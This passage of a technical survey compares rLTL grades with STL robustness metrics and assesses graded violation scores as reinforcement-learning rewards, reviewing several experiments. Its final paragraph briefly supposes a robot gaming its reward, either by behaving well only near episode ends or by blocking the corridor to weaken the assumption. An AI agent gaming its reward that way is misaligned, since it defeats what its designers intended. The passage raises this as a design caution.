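The rLTL rule for implication can also be applied to real numbers. "And" is again a minimum, so residuation gives "A implies B" the value +∞ if B is at least A, and B otherwise. The robot in the example would then get −1. But the rule compares metres of free corridor with metres of distance from people, and nothing suggests that losing half a metre of one is as bad as losing half a metre of the other. rLTL can compare an assumption with a guarantee because its grades have no units.

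### Recordings that end

Many STL formulas have time limits, so a finite recording can settle their value. While a recording is still running, a monitor can report an interval that must contain the final value (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*). Suppose the robot has to stay at least 1 metre away for 60 seconds, and its closest distance in the first 20 seconds is 1.3 metres. The final value is then between −1 and 0.3, because a distance can't be negative. If the robot's closest distance later drops to 0.9 metres, the upper end falls to −0.1. For the same requirement without a time limit, an rLTL monitor can't report anything more definite than 0??1.

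Fainekos and Pappas also allow infinite signals, but they warn that their framework can't capture convergence. The signal e⁻ᵗ approaches 0 without reaching it, so it violates "eventually at most 0", yet its robustness under their rules is 0, which is inconclusive. They concentrate on finite signals partly because control theory already has mature methods for long-run behaviour. rLTL's middle grades differ only in what they require of long-run behaviour, so rLTL is stronger on infinite runs and Fainekos and Pappas's approach is stronger on finite ones.

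### How the worst moment hides the others

X and Y have the same signal robustness because "always" takes the minimum over time, which depends only on the worst moment. "And" also takes a minimum, so if a robot breaks three requirements equally badly and then improves on two of them, its robustness stays the same. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. It makes improvement hard to detect for an algorithm that searches for better behaviour. Minimum and maximum also have corners where they are not differentiable, which rules out many optimization methods.

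One remedy is to smooth the corners. A common replacement for the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ is

(1/β) · ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)),

and the minimum has a similar formula. Every value now has some influence, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true maximum. The cost is that the sign is no longer reliable. Suppose a robot has to meet at least one of two requirements and misses both by 0.1. With β = 5, the smoothed maximum is about +0.04, which wrongly suggests success.

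Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use averages instead and keep the sign correct. If "always" fails at any step, its value is the mean of the margins over all steps, with positive margins counted as 0. If it holds at every step, they add 1 to each margin, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. They also normalize all signals to lie between −1 and 1. Without this normalization, which doesn't affect the order, the three traces get the following values:

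| Length of the recording | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 10 steps | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 steps | −0.001 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

Averaging gives all three traces different scores unless the recording is exactly ten steps long. It ranks Y above Z in shorter recordings, as signal robustness does, and Z above Y in longer ones, as rLTL does. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the recording, when it should be the designer's choice. In a long enough recording, even a collision has almost no effect on the average.

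The average also no longer shows how large a disturbance can be before the verdict changes. If the margins at two steps are 0.01 and 0.99, the value is about 0.42, yet a disturbance of 0.02 at the first step is enough to violate the requirement. The value can also jump. If one of two requirements has a margin of 1 while the other's margin falls to 0, their combined value drops abruptly from about 0.41 to 0. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) adds that gradient-based optimization may not converge with this measure.

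Another option is to keep more than one number, as Donzé and Maler's space-time robustness does by giving how long the signal maintains each margin. A robot might keep 2 metres away for five seconds and 1.2 metres away for twenty. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of the temporal operators to STL. Their value is, very roughly, the area under the curve that relates margin to time, which again reduces the trade-off to one number.

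Some of these costs are unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule for "and" can have all three of the following properties:

- It is sound, meaning that its sign always gives the right verdict.
- It is idempotent, meaning that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged.
- It is smooth everywhere.

To see why, suppose one margin is 0 and the other is positive. Soundness and continuity force the combined value to be 0, however large the positive margin is. The same holds with the two margins exchanged, so at the point where both are 0, the slope with respect to each margin is 0. If the rule is smooth there, raising both margins to a tiny ε should change the combined value by much less than ε, but idempotence requires the combined value to be ε.

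They then relax smoothness and require that raising one of several equal margins always raises the combined value. This rules out associativity, so the result depends on how a designer groups the requirements. If the combined value must also stay between the lowest and highest margins and scale with them, the rule can't be monotone. Their own rule has all these properties, so raising a margin can lower the combined value. With the setting used in their experiments, if one margin is −1, raising the other from −0.5 to +1 lowers the combined value from about −0.93 to almost exactly −1.

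Researchers continue to propose alternatives to minimum and maximum. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several and adds a new one. But according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), minimum and maximum are still the most common choice in testing and monitoring. That seems reasonable when the main concern is whether measurement error could overturn the verdict.

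### Is there an argument for minimum and maximum?

Anevlavis and colleagues, who argue for each connective of rLTL, complain that the two founding papers on signal robustness contain "no discussion of the specific choices made" in designing their many-valued semantics.

The complaint is only partly fair, because the distance interpretation explains why "and" has to be the minimum. If a signal could change by 0.2 before breaking one requirement and by 0.5 before breaking another, it could change by 0.2 before breaking either. The case for using the maximum for "or" is weaker, since a signal that breaks one requirement may still meet the other, as in the example with the overlapping ranges. The maximum may therefore be too low, but it is the highest estimate that is always safe if we know only the two margins.

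The argument depends on measuring the distance between signals by their largest difference at any moment. If we instead added up the differences over all steps, the distance from satisfying "always at least 1 metre away" would be 0.1 for X, infinite for Y and 1 for Z. This ranks Z above Y, as rLTL does, and X above Z, as signal robustness does. Fainekos and Pappas use the largest difference because it is the standard metric for such signals, but they don't argue that it is the best measure of how bad a violation is.

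The distance argument also assumes that the true-or-false verdict is useful, since the distance measures how far a signal is from changing that verdict. It can't correct an unhelpful verdict, such as "true" for a robot that touches somebody throughout a run in which a trolley once narrowed the corridor. rLTL has a clear advantage in such cases.

### Combining grades and margins

Anevlavis and colleagues describe the two approaches as "orthogonal and complementary", and the definitions suggest a simple way to combine them. If we replace the atomic propositions in a grade's four LTL formulas with STL predicates, each formula has a signal robustness, and the grade becomes a list of four margins:

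| Trace | □ | ◇□ | □◇ | ◇ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Z | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The signs of the margins reproduce the grades 0111, 0000 and 0111, and their sizes distinguish X from Z. Combining rLTL with STL would also handle the broken assumption better than STL alone. An rLTL implication has the grade 1111 only if all four of its LTL implications hold, so its first margin is the smallest of their four margins. With the trolley and the robot that touches somebody throughout, those margins are 0.5, −1, −1 and −1, so the first margin is −1, whereas STL alone gives 0.5.

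Such a logic would have the problems of both approaches. A margin of 0 would not determine the corresponding bit, the result would again depend on units, and the second and third margins would still require an infinite run or a model of the system. No published work appears to have developed or tested this combination.

A designer can already compute the grade and the margin separately and use one to break ties in the other. Ranking by grade first gives the order X, Z, Y, and ranking by margin first gives X, Y, Z.

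## Grades of violation as rewards for learning agents

A literature search found no experiments that used rLTL grades to train an agent. Adalat and Belardinelli come closest. Citing Anevlavis and colleagues, they propose robust specifications as future work, for a curriculum in which an agent moves on to a harder task only once it has reliably learned an easier one. We therefore have to judge whether grades would help a learner from the definitions, theory about learning LTL goals, and experiments with other graded rewards.

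Grades of violation are attractive as rewards because a robot that came too close once could receive a higher reward than one that never keeps its distance, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0.

### Turning five grades into one number

A reward is a number, so a designer has to give each grade a score. Suppose each bit k has a positive weight wₖ, and a run's score is the sum of the weights of the bits that are 1. Then 0000 scores 0, 0001 scores w₄, 0011 scores w₃ + w₄, and so on. Any score that starts at 0 and rises with the grade has this form, with wₖ as the size of each step up. The expected score of a policy is

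w₁ · P(bit 1 = 1) + w₂ · P(bit 2 = 1) + w₃ · P(bit 3 = 1) + w₄ · P(bit 4 = 1).

For ⊡q, this is a weighted sum of the probabilities of □q, ◇□q, □◇q and ◇q.

The weights can determine which policy is best. Suppose policy A always gets 0111, while policy B gets 1111 with probability 0.7 and 0000 with probability 0.3.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(bit 1 = 1) | 0 | 0.7 |
| P(bit k = 1) for k = 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.7 |
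| Expected score if the grades score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Expected score if the grades score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both scales respect the order of the grades, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. B scores higher whenever 0111 is worth less than 70% of 1111. rLTL doesn't set this percentage, because it specifies only that 0111 lies between 0011 and 1111. The better choice therefore depends on the application. A hospital would probably choose A if B means that three robots in ten never keep their distance. But if q means that a sample stays sterile and a single lapse ruins it, 0111 is hardly better than 0000, and B is the sensible choice.

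LTL has only two truth values, so every score that rewards success more than failure ranks policies by their probability of success. With five grades, the designer must fix three ratios between the four weights. Tabuada and Neider wanted to spare designers from supplying numbers, but a learner that maximizes an expected score needs those numbers.

Some policies can be ranked using only the order of the grades. Suppose policy C gets 1111 on half of its runs and 0111 on the other half. Its four probabilities are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, none of which is lower than A's, so C beats A whatever the weights. The order alone still can't rank C against B, because B is more likely to get 1111 and C is more likely to get at least 0111.

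### Strict priorities and thresholds

A designer could avoid weights by ranking the objectives and letting each one matter only when all the higher-ranked ones are tied. This is lexicographic learning, which Bozkurt and colleagues list among the possible extensions of their own reward method. For grades, the designer would still have to choose where to begin:

- If the priority is to maximize the probability of 1111, B wins with 0.7 against 0.
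- If the priority is to minimize the probability of 0000, A wins with 0 against 0.3.

Both rules can lead to extreme results. Under the first, a policy that gets 1111 in one run out of 1,000 and 0000 in all the others beats A. Under the second, a policy that always gets 0001 beats one that gets 1111 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 0000 in the other. A learner can also only estimate these probabilities, so it can't tell whether two policies are exactly tied. Somebody again has to choose a number, this time for how close two policies must be to count as tied.

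The designer could instead use a threshold, as in Zimmermann's two robust probabilistic logics. In the more general one, the grade of P≥λ(φ) is the highest grade that φ reaches with probability at least λ. If λ is 0.9, A gets 0111 and B gets 0000. If λ is 0.6, A still gets 0111 but B gets 1111. The designer has to choose only one number, and a probability is easier to interpret than a weight. But the threshold hides what happens on the remaining runs. With λ at 0.6, B would still get 1111 if its other runs all had the grade 0111.

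The placement of the threshold matters when a specification has an assumption. Suppose somebody blocks the corridor once on half of all runs and never on the other half, and the robot comes too close exactly once on every run. Zimmermann's logics allow two readings of the specification:

- P≥0.9(⊡p) ⇒ P≥0.95(⊡q) compares the assumption and the guarantee only after combining all the runs. Both sides have the grade 0111, so the implication is fully true.
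- P≥0.9(⊡p ⇒ ⊡q) compares them on each run. The robot has no excuse on the half of the runs with a clear corridor, so the implication has the grade 0111.

An engineer who wants to judge the robot by the conditions it actually faced should use the second formula.

Zimmermann's logics apply to Markov chains, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once an agent follows a fixed policy. If every temporal operator has its own probability threshold, model checking takes polynomial time. Without this restriction, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The ordinary probabilistic logics have the same complexity in both cases. Zimmermann doesn't consider how to find a good policy, and a search for later work on these logics found none.

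### How noise makes every policy look the same

As in Fischer's monitoring method, we can use the fact that a run of a finite Markov chain almost certainly ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Which states this final set contains largely determines the grade of ⊡q:

| States in the final set | Grade of ⊡q |
| --- | --- |
| q holds in all of them | 1111 or 0111 |
| q holds in some and fails in others | 0011 |
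| q fails in all of them | 0001 or 0000 |

Now suppose that people sometimes step in front of the robot, so that q fails with a probability of at least one in a million at every step, whatever the robot does. The probability of n more steps without a failure is at most 0.999999ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so failures recur forever with probability 1. If steps at which q holds also recur forever with probability 1, every policy gets the grade 0011 for ⊡q.

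A robot that comes too close at one step in a million then earns the same score as one that comes too close at 99 steps in 100. No choice of weights gives them different scores, so no learning algorithm can use this reward to find the better policy. Strict priorities and thresholds fail for the same reason.

Adding an assumption doesn't help if the corridor also keeps getting blocked and clearing again. The assumption ⊡p then has the grade 0011 too, so ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q has the grade 1111 under every policy. An agent would learn nothing because it would receive the maximum reward from the first episode on.

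LTL doesn't work here either, because □q has probability 0 under every policy. The careful robot differs from the reckless one in how often q fails, and neither logic can express a long-run percentage. A simple reward for completing an episode without a failure would be more useful. Over 500 steps, a robot with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a robot with a 1% chance.

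The grades are more informative when the agent's choices determine where it ends up. In the earlier hospital example, a learner could earn more reward by choosing the empty wing over the crowded corridor. The grades would be similarly useful for irreversible breakdowns if only some policies avoid them.

Because of the same fact about final sets, the five grades may add less to probabilistic CTL than to CTL. Zimmermann points out that on finite Markov chains, ordinary probabilistic CTL, unlike CTL, can already express that, with probability 1, p holds from some step on. It is an open question whether adding the grades makes probabilistic CTL more expressive.

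### Can an agent learn long-run goals?

Even when the best policy is clearly better than the others, a learner may be unable to find it reliably. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. After observing some number of transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of transitions required may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

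Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can offer this guarantee only for formulas whose truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps, such as p ∧ ○p. None of the four patterns □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p has such a limit.

Their simplest illustration involves an agent with two actions. One action takes the agent to the goal with a small probability x and otherwise leaves it where it is. The other leads to a trap with the same probability. Always choosing the first action is certain to reach the goal eventually, but the agent doesn't know which action is which. If x is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of seeing either outcome in 10,000 attempts. If it sees neither, it has to guess. More attempts help for this x, but for any number of attempts, some smaller x makes them almost useless.

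Graded scores don't remove the difficulty. If p holds only at the goal and the agent stays in the goal or the trap once it reaches either, ⊡p has the grade 0111 when it reaches the goal and 0000 when it reaches the trap. The grades don't help an agent that never reaches either one choose its actions.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to avoid their negative result, such as restricting the goals to a fixed horizon or making assumptions about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) takes the second approach. Its bound on the number of samples is polynomial in the usual quantities and in the "recurrence time", which is roughly how long a finite run needs before it shows the long-run behaviour. In the example with two actions, the recurrence time grows as x shrinks, so the bound doesn't contradict the negative result. The bound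 is helpful mainly to a designer who can say how quickly the system settles down.

Another option is to replace the LTL goal with discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. For □◇p, Bozkurt and colleagues describe a scheme that can be written as follows. The agent earns a small reward r at every clear step and nothing at a blocked step. All later rewards shrink by a factor of 1 − r after a clear step, but only by 1 − r² after a blocked one. The discounted total then works out as follows:

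| Corridor | Total if r = 0.1 | Total if r = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear at every step | 1 | 1 |
| clear at step 0 and every 100th step after it, forever | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| clear for three steps, then blocked forever | 0.27 | 0.003 |

Only the first two corridors satisfy □◇p. With r = 0.1, the third gives a higher total reward than the second, so an agent could learn to prefer a corridor that violates the formula. With r = 0.001, the totals are in the right order, but a corridor that clears even less often would need an even smaller r.

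*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes methods like this as proxies, because they match the LTL goal only in a limit that no actual parameter setting reaches. In practice, the designer has to choose the parameters without knowing the environment. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proposes a different reward and discounting scheme and analyses how to choose its parameters from properties of the environment.

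To extend such a scheme to rLTL, a designer could use one automaton for each bit and weight its rewards by wₖ. But each automaton's discount depends on its current state, and the four automata will often be in states that require different discounts. Standard algorithms use one discount at a time, so adding the four rewards would not give the expected score.

### Graded rewards in experiments

Other graded rewards do have experimental support. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) used a form of signal robustness as the reward. Adalat and Belardinelli object that computing this value requires the whole run, so the feedback still comes late. Several newer methods give feedback at every step. For example, Singh and Saha's *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* generates rewards in real time from a quantitative reading of temporal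 logic.

Adalat and Belardinelli's own method gives each atomic proposition a value between 0 and 1. For a pole that should stay upright, the value falls from 1 when the pole is vertical to 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians. A program called a quantitative reward monitor combines these values by taking minimums and maximums, as signal robustness does. After each step, it gives the agent the formula's current value as its reward.

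They compared three rewards on 12 simulated tasks: their own, one from a monitor whose only verdicts are true and false, and the hand-designed reward that came with each task. The table shows some of the results, measured as average task completion over all of training.

| Task | Hand-designed | True or false | Quantitative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
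| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false monitor on every task except Frozen Lake, but the gain varied greatly. On the three safety tasks, which take place on small grids, the gain was under two percentage points. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that true-or-false signals were often the simpler choice on small grids, because a plain measure of distance ignores obstacles and can send an agent the wrong way. The hand-designed rewards did better than the quantitative monitor on nine of the 12 tasks. A finer scale therefore helps most when the designer can measure progress well, and rLTL does not provide those measurements.

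Their treatment of safety is almost the opposite of rLTL's. Once an agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives it a fixed penalty or zero reward at every step for the rest of the episode, which is meant to deter violations such as running a red light. But an agent that violates the formula at step 3 of a 500-step episode then has no incentive to behave well for the remaining 497 steps. Under rLTL, an agent that recovers would rank above one that doesn't.

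#### Progress through an automaton

Bozkurt and colleagues reward an agent for progress through a specification. They translate an STL formula into a timed automaton, which tracks how long ago certain events occurred. The resulting reward machine gives the agent a reward at every step according to how much of the automaton is in accepting states. In their example, whenever a signal leaves a target region, it has to return within one time unit, and the highest possible reward per step is 0.1. The agent gets 0.08 when the signal is just inside the edge of the region, 0.07 when it is exactly on the edge, and 0.09 at the next step, when it is well inside.

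The experiments tested the method on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each, a position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines received the STL robustness as a reward at every step. They tracked past observations using either a window of the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a recurrent neural network.

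Bozkurt and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds for 400,000 steps. On the easier version, the reward machine quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate and outperformed the baselines on every task except Fetch, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder version, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near 100%. The theory requires two discount factors that depend on r, but the experiments used 0.99 throughout, so the results don't directly test it.

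The most interesting result for rLTL is that a simplified version, which treats each predicate as true or false, satisfied the specification almost as often as the full method, though generally by smaller margins. An agent can therefore learn well from true-or-false propositions if the reward tracks its progress. But the reward machine also gave the agent a better memory than the baselines had, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

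A similar idea works with general monitors. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a monitor with four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false and false. They base the reward on the verdict and the monitor's state, and also show this state to the agent. Agents that could see the state learned history-dependent tasks more effectively than those that couldn't.

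An rLTL monitor could play the same role, but its output for ⊡q stops changing once q has both held and failed. After that, the agent would get the same feedback whether it behaved well or badly.

#### Following a tube

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, choose one way of satisfying the formula and then reward the agent for following it. They compute a "spatiotemporal tube", a region that moves and changes size over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at position x is k · (r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖), where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre, 0 at the edge and negative outside. The agent gets feedback at every step and needs to know only its current state and the time.

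Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. Training took about an hour for a wheeled robot and about 15 minutes each for a cart-pole system and a spacecraft. The cart-pole briefly left its tube but recovered. The learned controller for the spacecraft stayed within the actuator limits, which an existing controller exceeded. They compare their method's features with those of other methods but report no numerical comparison with another learning method, so we can't tell how much the tube speeds up learning.

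The tube also adds preferences that the formula doesn't contain. A robot that satisfies the formula by a different route gets a negative reward for being outside the tube. Under rLTL, both routes would get the grade 1111, so the grade is a fairer way to judge the result, though the tube gives the agent better guidance.

#### When partial credit becomes a trap

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let a designer set a reward for each stage of a task and use STL formulas to detect when the agent reaches it. In a grid world, the agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. They compared staged rewards with a reward given only for opening the door, using the same learning algorithm and five training runs for each grid size. The agents with staged rewards could also see which stage they had reached.

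| Grid | Average reward, staged | Average reward, door only | Average steps, staged | Average steps, door only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 25 | 182 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 27 | 926 |

The advantage mostly grew with grid size, though the agents without staged rewards also did badly on the smallest grid, 6 × 6, averaging 0.18. The individual averages are rough because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

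Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used a cart-pole task in which the cart had to visit a region A on the left and then stay in a region B on the right. The agent earned 1 point per step for keeping the pole upright, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents reached A and stayed there, earning around 800 points in total instead of about 3,000. The researchers solved this by ending an episode if the cart stayed on the left too long. In all ten training runs, the agent then learned the full task.

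An rLTL score could create the same trap. An agent that has learned to get 0111 reliably may have to risk 0000 while it looks for a policy that gets 1111. If 0111 earns three quarters of the maximum reward, the agent may stop exploring. A designer can make the last step larger, as in the scale 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1, but then an agent that is still failing badly gets less reward for improving.

Hindsight experience replay can also speed up learning, without giving partial credit. It treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent did achieve. If a robot delivers a box to the wrong shelf, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach that shelf. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) found that a version adapted to their logic was essential for tasks with complex goals. The objective remains true or false, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much a near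 miss is worth.

A designer with a rough model of the environment might still get step-by-step guidance from rLTL. The adaptive controllers of Nayak and colleagues track the best grade that the system can still guarantee. The designer could assign that grade a value Φ and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step, where γ is the discount factor. This addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The agent would gain reward when a higher grade became achievable and lose reward when its actions ruled one out. Nobody appears to have tried this method, and if the model were accurate, the designer could compute a controller directly. The method also gives no guidance while the best available grade stays the same.

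### Where grades would be most useful

The case for rLTL is stronger when a designer is evaluating agents that have already learned. Suppose two policies satisfy □q on 90% of runs. On the remaining runs, the first policy always recovers, for a grade of 0111, while the second ends up permanently too close to people, for a grade of 0001. Both would have the same satisfaction rate, which is the main measure that Bozkurt and colleagues report. The probabilities of the four bits would be 0.9, 1, 1, 1 for the first policy and 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1 for the second, so the first is better whatever the weights.

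The designer can compute these probabilities from a model of the environment, because the policy turns the model into a Markov chain. Without a model, the designer can run test episodes and estimate how often q holds throughout an episode or never holds in it, but estimating the middle bits requires assumptions about what happens after the episode ends.

Grades can also serve as minimum requirements. A hospital could require that ⊡q reach at least 0111 on 99% of runs and let the robot maximize the number of parcels it delivers. This constrains the probability of a single LTL formula, ◇□q, so the hospital doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a higher grade is worth. If the environment is unknown, no fixed amount of training can guarantee that the robot meets the constraint. If the environment is noisy, 0111 may be impossible, and the hospital would do better to limit how often q fails.

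The most distinctive use of these grades is to judge what an agent does after an assumption breaks. Suppose that in 30% of runs somebody leaves a trolley in the corridor at step 0 and removes it before step 1, whatever the robot does. Two policies always keep their distance if there is no trolley. After a trolley, the first comes too close once and then keeps its distance, while the second never keeps its distance. Both satisfy □p ⇒ □q with probability 1, so an LTL reward gives a learner no reason to prefer either.

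For ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q, the policy that recovers always gets 1111. The other gets 1111 on 70% of runs and 0000 on the rest. Each bit is more likely to be 1 under the policy that recovers, so every score that rises with the grade ranks that policy higher. Here the grades change which behaviour the reward favours, and the designer doesn't have to choose the weights carefully.

Training on this reward would still require a way to score finite episodes. A simple rule would treat the robot as recovered if it kept its distance for the last 100 steps. The designer would have to choose that number. A robot could also learn to behave well only near the end of an episode, so episodes should end at unpredictable times. If the robot could block the corridor itself, it might learn to lower the assumption's grade instead of improving its own behaviour.
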